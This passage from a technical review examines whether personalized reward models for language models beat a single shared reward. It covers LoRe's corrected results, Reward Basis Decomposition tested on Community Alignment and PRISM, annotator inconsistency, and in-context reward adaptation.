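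Fixing the formatting lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model that supplied the features. According to Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the bug had affected the published figures. The published accuracy was 71%, not 98%, so the size of the bug's effect on it is unclear, but the PRISM result is no longer good evidence for personalization.

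LoRe's other results are harder to dismiss, but they show less. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 150 comparisons from each training annotator, it reached 66.5% accuracy, against 63.7% for a single reward function. The test included only 40 annotators, and Eldagla and colleagues did not repeat it. LoRe did best on simulated users, with 93.8% against 86.4%, but the simulation gave each user a non-negative blend of ten existing reward models, which is the same structure LoRe assumes.

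### Separating the shared reward from the personal ones

Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to measure what the personal part of such a model contributes. It splits each person's weights into a population term and a personal term:

$$w_u=\bar w+\delta_u .$$

The weights can be negative. Two ridge penalties shrink the shared reward, *V*w̄, and the personal deviations, *V*δᵤ. Setting every δᵤ to zero after training leaves one reward function for everybody, and the resulting change in accuracy measures the contribution of the personal terms.

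The main test used Community Alignment, a dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), collected from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median annotator chose among four responses 67 times, compared with a median of 19 comparisons in PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues used only the English data and sampled 200 people with at least 50 usable pairs each. The median person had 225 pairs, though one choice among four responses can produce three pairs. They tested ranks 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20, with five random seeds.

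| Reward model | Accuracy on new comparisons |
|---|---|
| Original reward model | 64.0% |
| LoRe, rank 1 | 63.6% |
| LoRe, ranks 5 to 20 | 60.8% |
| Reward Basis Decomposition, ranks 5 to 20 | 67.0% |

The 3-point gain over the original model came entirely from the shared reward. Removing the personal terms changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs. On PRISM, the shared reward reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 59.0% for the original model, and a reward function fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than one fitted to someone else.

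Eldagla and colleagues attribute LoRe's overfitting to its lack of a penalty rather than its capacity, and the rank-1 results support their explanation. At that rank, LoRe has no personal differences and those in the penalized method contribute nothing, so each method amounts to a single reward function. The penalized method was still more than 3 points better. Rank mattered only for LoRe, where extra columns gave it more room to memorize.

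The penalty on δᵤ doesn't explain the lack of personal gains, since none of the nine strengths tested, from 0 to 16, made a reliable difference. However, training always stopped when validation results levelled off, and early stopping can keep personal terms small even without a penalty. People with more data showed no gain either, including the 37 with at least 250 pairs.

The personal terms did not help new people either. The researchers froze the shared parts and fitted only δᵤ for 60 people the model had not seen. Adapting to five pairs per person made performance slightly worse. The drop shrank with more data, but even 50 pairs produced no gain. The shared reward itself beat the original model by 2.9 points on these people, about as much as on the people it was trained on.

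### What planted preferences rule out

A null result is informative only if the method would have found any real differences. Eldagla and colleagues checked this with 60 artificial people who had known tastes on ten concepts. For 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two of these people wanted opposite responses. Reward functions fitted to each person were right 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a single function.

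They also planted a preference in PRISM's own features by choosing a direction, removing the existing preference along it, and making one group of people favour it and another oppose it. With about 15 pairs per person and a signal half as large as the typical difference between two responses, accuracy on new comparisons rose from 54% to 83%.

These controls show that the method can learn personal rewards, and that 15 pairs can be enough to learn a strong, simple difference. They are much weaker evidence about subtle differences, because even the weakest planted signal was large. The artificial population was also simpler than its ten concepts suggest. A single signed column reached 89% accuracy, so most of the disagreement lay along one dimension. Two groups with opposite preferences on one dimension are much easier to find than a small group with its own distinct preference.

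Both controls planted the preferences in the frozen features themselves. They therefore cannot reveal whether those features contain the information that distinguishes real people.

### Weak differences or too little data

The simplest reading of the null result is that individual differences are small compared with what people share. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, offer the best evidence for this, because they asked real people to judge personalized chatbots. Two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants returned and talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which:

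- a generic Llama model with 8 billion parameters
- the same model fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM choices
- a version fine-tuned on the same choices with a learned code for each person
- a Llama model with a description of the person in its prompt

On a 100-point scale, people rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the generic model and the personal version 5.8 points above it. The pooled version therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement without personalization. When people chose among the four first responses, the personal version won 32% of the time and the pooled version 28%, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

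Even the small personal gain may have come from the personal version's extra trainable parts or different training objective rather than from the personal code. Participants never talked to a version tuned for someone else, so the experiment can't show whether they needed their own code or any code would have worked. Changing tastes probably don't explain why the gain was so small, since 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they wrote down in 2023 still described them.

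Too little data could also hide moderate differences. Suppose most people choose direct responses, but one person chooses the cautious response 60% of the time, and only 13% of pairs involve this trade-off. Fifteen training pairs would include about two relevant ones. Suppose we infer the person's preference from the majority of the relevant pairs and guess when they split. With two pairs, this method would be right 60% of the time. The median person in the Community Alignment test had about 135 training pairs, of which about 18 would be relevant, and the method would then be right 80% of the time. In practice, accuracy would be lower because several pairs can come from one choice.

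A shortage of data is therefore a good explanation for the PRISM results but a weaker one for Community Alignment, where the people with the most data showed no gain. But a person can have hundreds of comparisons with only a few that concern an unusual preference.

### Features and responses that leave differences out

The frozen features came from a reward model trained to give one score per response. That training does little to preserve a distinction that matters to only a few people, and if the features lack that distinction, no choice of *V* or *w*ᵤ can restore it.

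Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did find a benefit on the same dataset, using different features. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, they trained a sparse autoencoder on general-purpose text embeddings. This network describes each pair of responses by a few readable differences, with about four of its 32 features active per pair. Giving each annotator their own weights on selected subjective features improved predictions on new Community Alignment comparisons, even with only a few examples per annotator.

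This conflicts with the strongest version of the null result, that nothing personal can be recovered from these data. But Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their features may not be the only reason their result differs. Overall, responses that made the answer depend on the reader's circumstances won only about 1 percentage point more often than others. People may not care about this feature, or they may care in opposite directions, which would mostly cancel out when their choices are pooled.

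A larger base model might supply better features, but the evidence is mixed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well reward models handle individual preferences, reports that InternLM2's accuracy averaged over three domains was 54% with 1.8 billion parameters, 71% with 7 billion and 66% with 20 billion. The smallest model may well lack capacity, but increasing the size beyond 7 billion parameters did not help.

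People's choices also can't reveal a preference if the available responses don't differ on it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if every candidate reply is secular, the two groups' choices look alike. In a survey of 15,000 people, the researchers found that values varied widely on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. The English responses of 21 language models covered only 41% of people's positions on these scales.

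PRISM sampled its responses from 21 models in the usual way. Zhang and colleagues relabelled those responses to favour one set of values, but fine-tuning a chatbot on them barely moved it towards those values. When they instead asked one model for four responses with "diverse values", the fine-tuned chatbots' win rates rose from near 50% to between 70% and 90%. An AI judge both labelled the responses and decided the wins, but the difference is large and makes PRISM's null result much less surprising.

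Community Alignment used the more varied responses, so this cannot be the main explanation there. But the English-only filter probably removed other differences, because two thirds of the dataset's comparisons are in other languages, and dropping them excludes many of the annotators from France, Italy and Brazil.

### People who contradict themselves

The remaining explanation is that many choices don't express a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same PRISM participant. In 136 of the 683 pairs (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

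The researchers sorted the 44 inconsistent cases with identical text by probable cause. They judged that in 57% the person had no real preference about the content, as with the greeting. In another 32% the person seemed to form a judgment on the spot, for example by treating a neutral answer as balanced one time and evasive the next. Only one case looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

Ratings exaggerate the problem for reward models, which learn from rankings. Someone who scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day may still rank the responses in the same order. *PRISM-X* provides a more relevant measure because participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations. The chatbot they rated highest was also the one they ranked first 69% of the time. Kirk and colleagues report an average rank correlation of 0.57, which means that a person's ratings and rankings agreed on about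 79% of pairs.

If the two answers were independent, the earlier formula for a group's ceiling would put the highest possible accuracy for one person between 79% and 88%. The shared reward model reached 63% on PRISM. The comparison is rough because whole conversations are probably easier to tell apart than the short responses in PRISM. But it suggests that inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall from perfect accuracy, and that reward models could still learn more about shared or personal preferences.

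Inconsistency doesn't seem to be concentrated in particular groups. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of it in a second dataset, about harmful prompts. A developer therefore has no good reason to dismiss a minority's choices as unusually noisy, and needs to ask people the same questions more than once to tell who is consistent.

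### Reading past choices without retraining

Another approach fits no personal weights at all. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) give a transformer, the type of network behind language models, a person's past choices along with a new pair of responses. In its simplest version, the predicted probability that the person will choose the second response is

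$$\sigma\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} z_l\,d_l^{\top}U\,d_q\Big).$$

The vector *d*_l is the difference in features between the two responses in past choice *l*, and *d*_q is the same difference for the new pair. The label *z*_l is +1 if the person chose the second response and −1 otherwise. Each past choice contributes to the prediction for the new pair, and the table *U*, which the network learns from many people, determines how much one kind of choice helps predict another. The network needs no further training for a new person, whose preferences don't have to fit a blend of *K* shared functions.

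Sun and colleagues prove that this network can mispredict some people's choices even with unlimited examples. Their proof covers only a single simplified layer, though they describe the problem as a limit of choice data itself. Logistic regression on one person's choices would recover their weights, given enough sufficiently varied comparisons. The network fails because people with strong preferences make nearly the same choices as people with very strong ones, and one fixed table cannot undo that compression for everyone.

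One proposed remedy is to add response times, on the theory that people decide faster when they care more. In a simulation with a small GPT-2 model, adding response times raised accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for a type of person absent from training, and lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% for familiar types. The 69.4% result matters most for minorities, since a group missing from the training data is like the absent type.

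In the test on real people, 42 participants chose between gambles on snack foods. With 16 past choices from a new participant, adding response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5%. Response times may help less with chatbot answers, because reading time also affects how long a person takes to choose.

Developers can also put a summary of someone's past choices into a chatbot's prompt. In *PRISM-X*, a chatbot prompted with personal information received 18% of first choices, compared with 22% for the generic one. Kirk and colleagues attribute most of this gap to shorter responses, so the result is weak evidence against using past choices as context.

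### What an average over individuals can hide

A null result averaged over 200 people can hide a real benefit for a few of them. If four people each gained 10 points from their personal terms, the average would rise by 0.2 points, about the size of the variation between runs. Losses for other people could offset larger gains. If ten people each gained 20 points, the average would not change if the other 190 each lost about 1 point to noise in their personal terms.

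The rank-1 results hint that the shared reward predicts some people's choices little better than chance. At rank 1, a personal term can change someone's rankings only by reversing all of them, which happened in 13 of 1,000 fits (200 people with five seeds each). If the shared reward had been right about two thirds of the time for these people, as it was for everyone else, each reversal would have lowered accuracy by more than 30 points. Overall average accuracy fell by only 0.07 points, or about 5 points per reversed fit if these people had a typical number of test pairs. The shared reward must therefore have been right only about half the time for them. They may be careless annotators, or they may have consistent tastes that are unrelated to the shared reward.

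Low-rank models are poorly suited to finding such tastes when few people share them. According to *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), models of this kind can learn a person's preferences unusually fast when people's weights span every direction of reward that could change which response is best. If almost nobody in the training data varies along some direction, the shared columns may not include it, and a new person's comparisons cannot add it while those columns stay frozen.

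A small group with a strong shared preference also has evidence that no single member has. Fifty PRISM participants with 15 comparisons each supply 750 between them. Reward Basis Decomposition can combine that evidence only if one of its shared columns happens to capture the group's taste, and it still shrinks each member towards the population separately. A direct test would add a term for the group,

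$$w_u=\bar w+\gamma_{g(u)}+\delta_u ,$$

where γ is common to all members of person *u*'s group *g*(*u*), and would report accuracy for each group with and without it. Community Alignment suits this test because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers could use some of those prompts to find people who repeatedly side together against the majority, and the rest to check whether a shared term predicts their choices.
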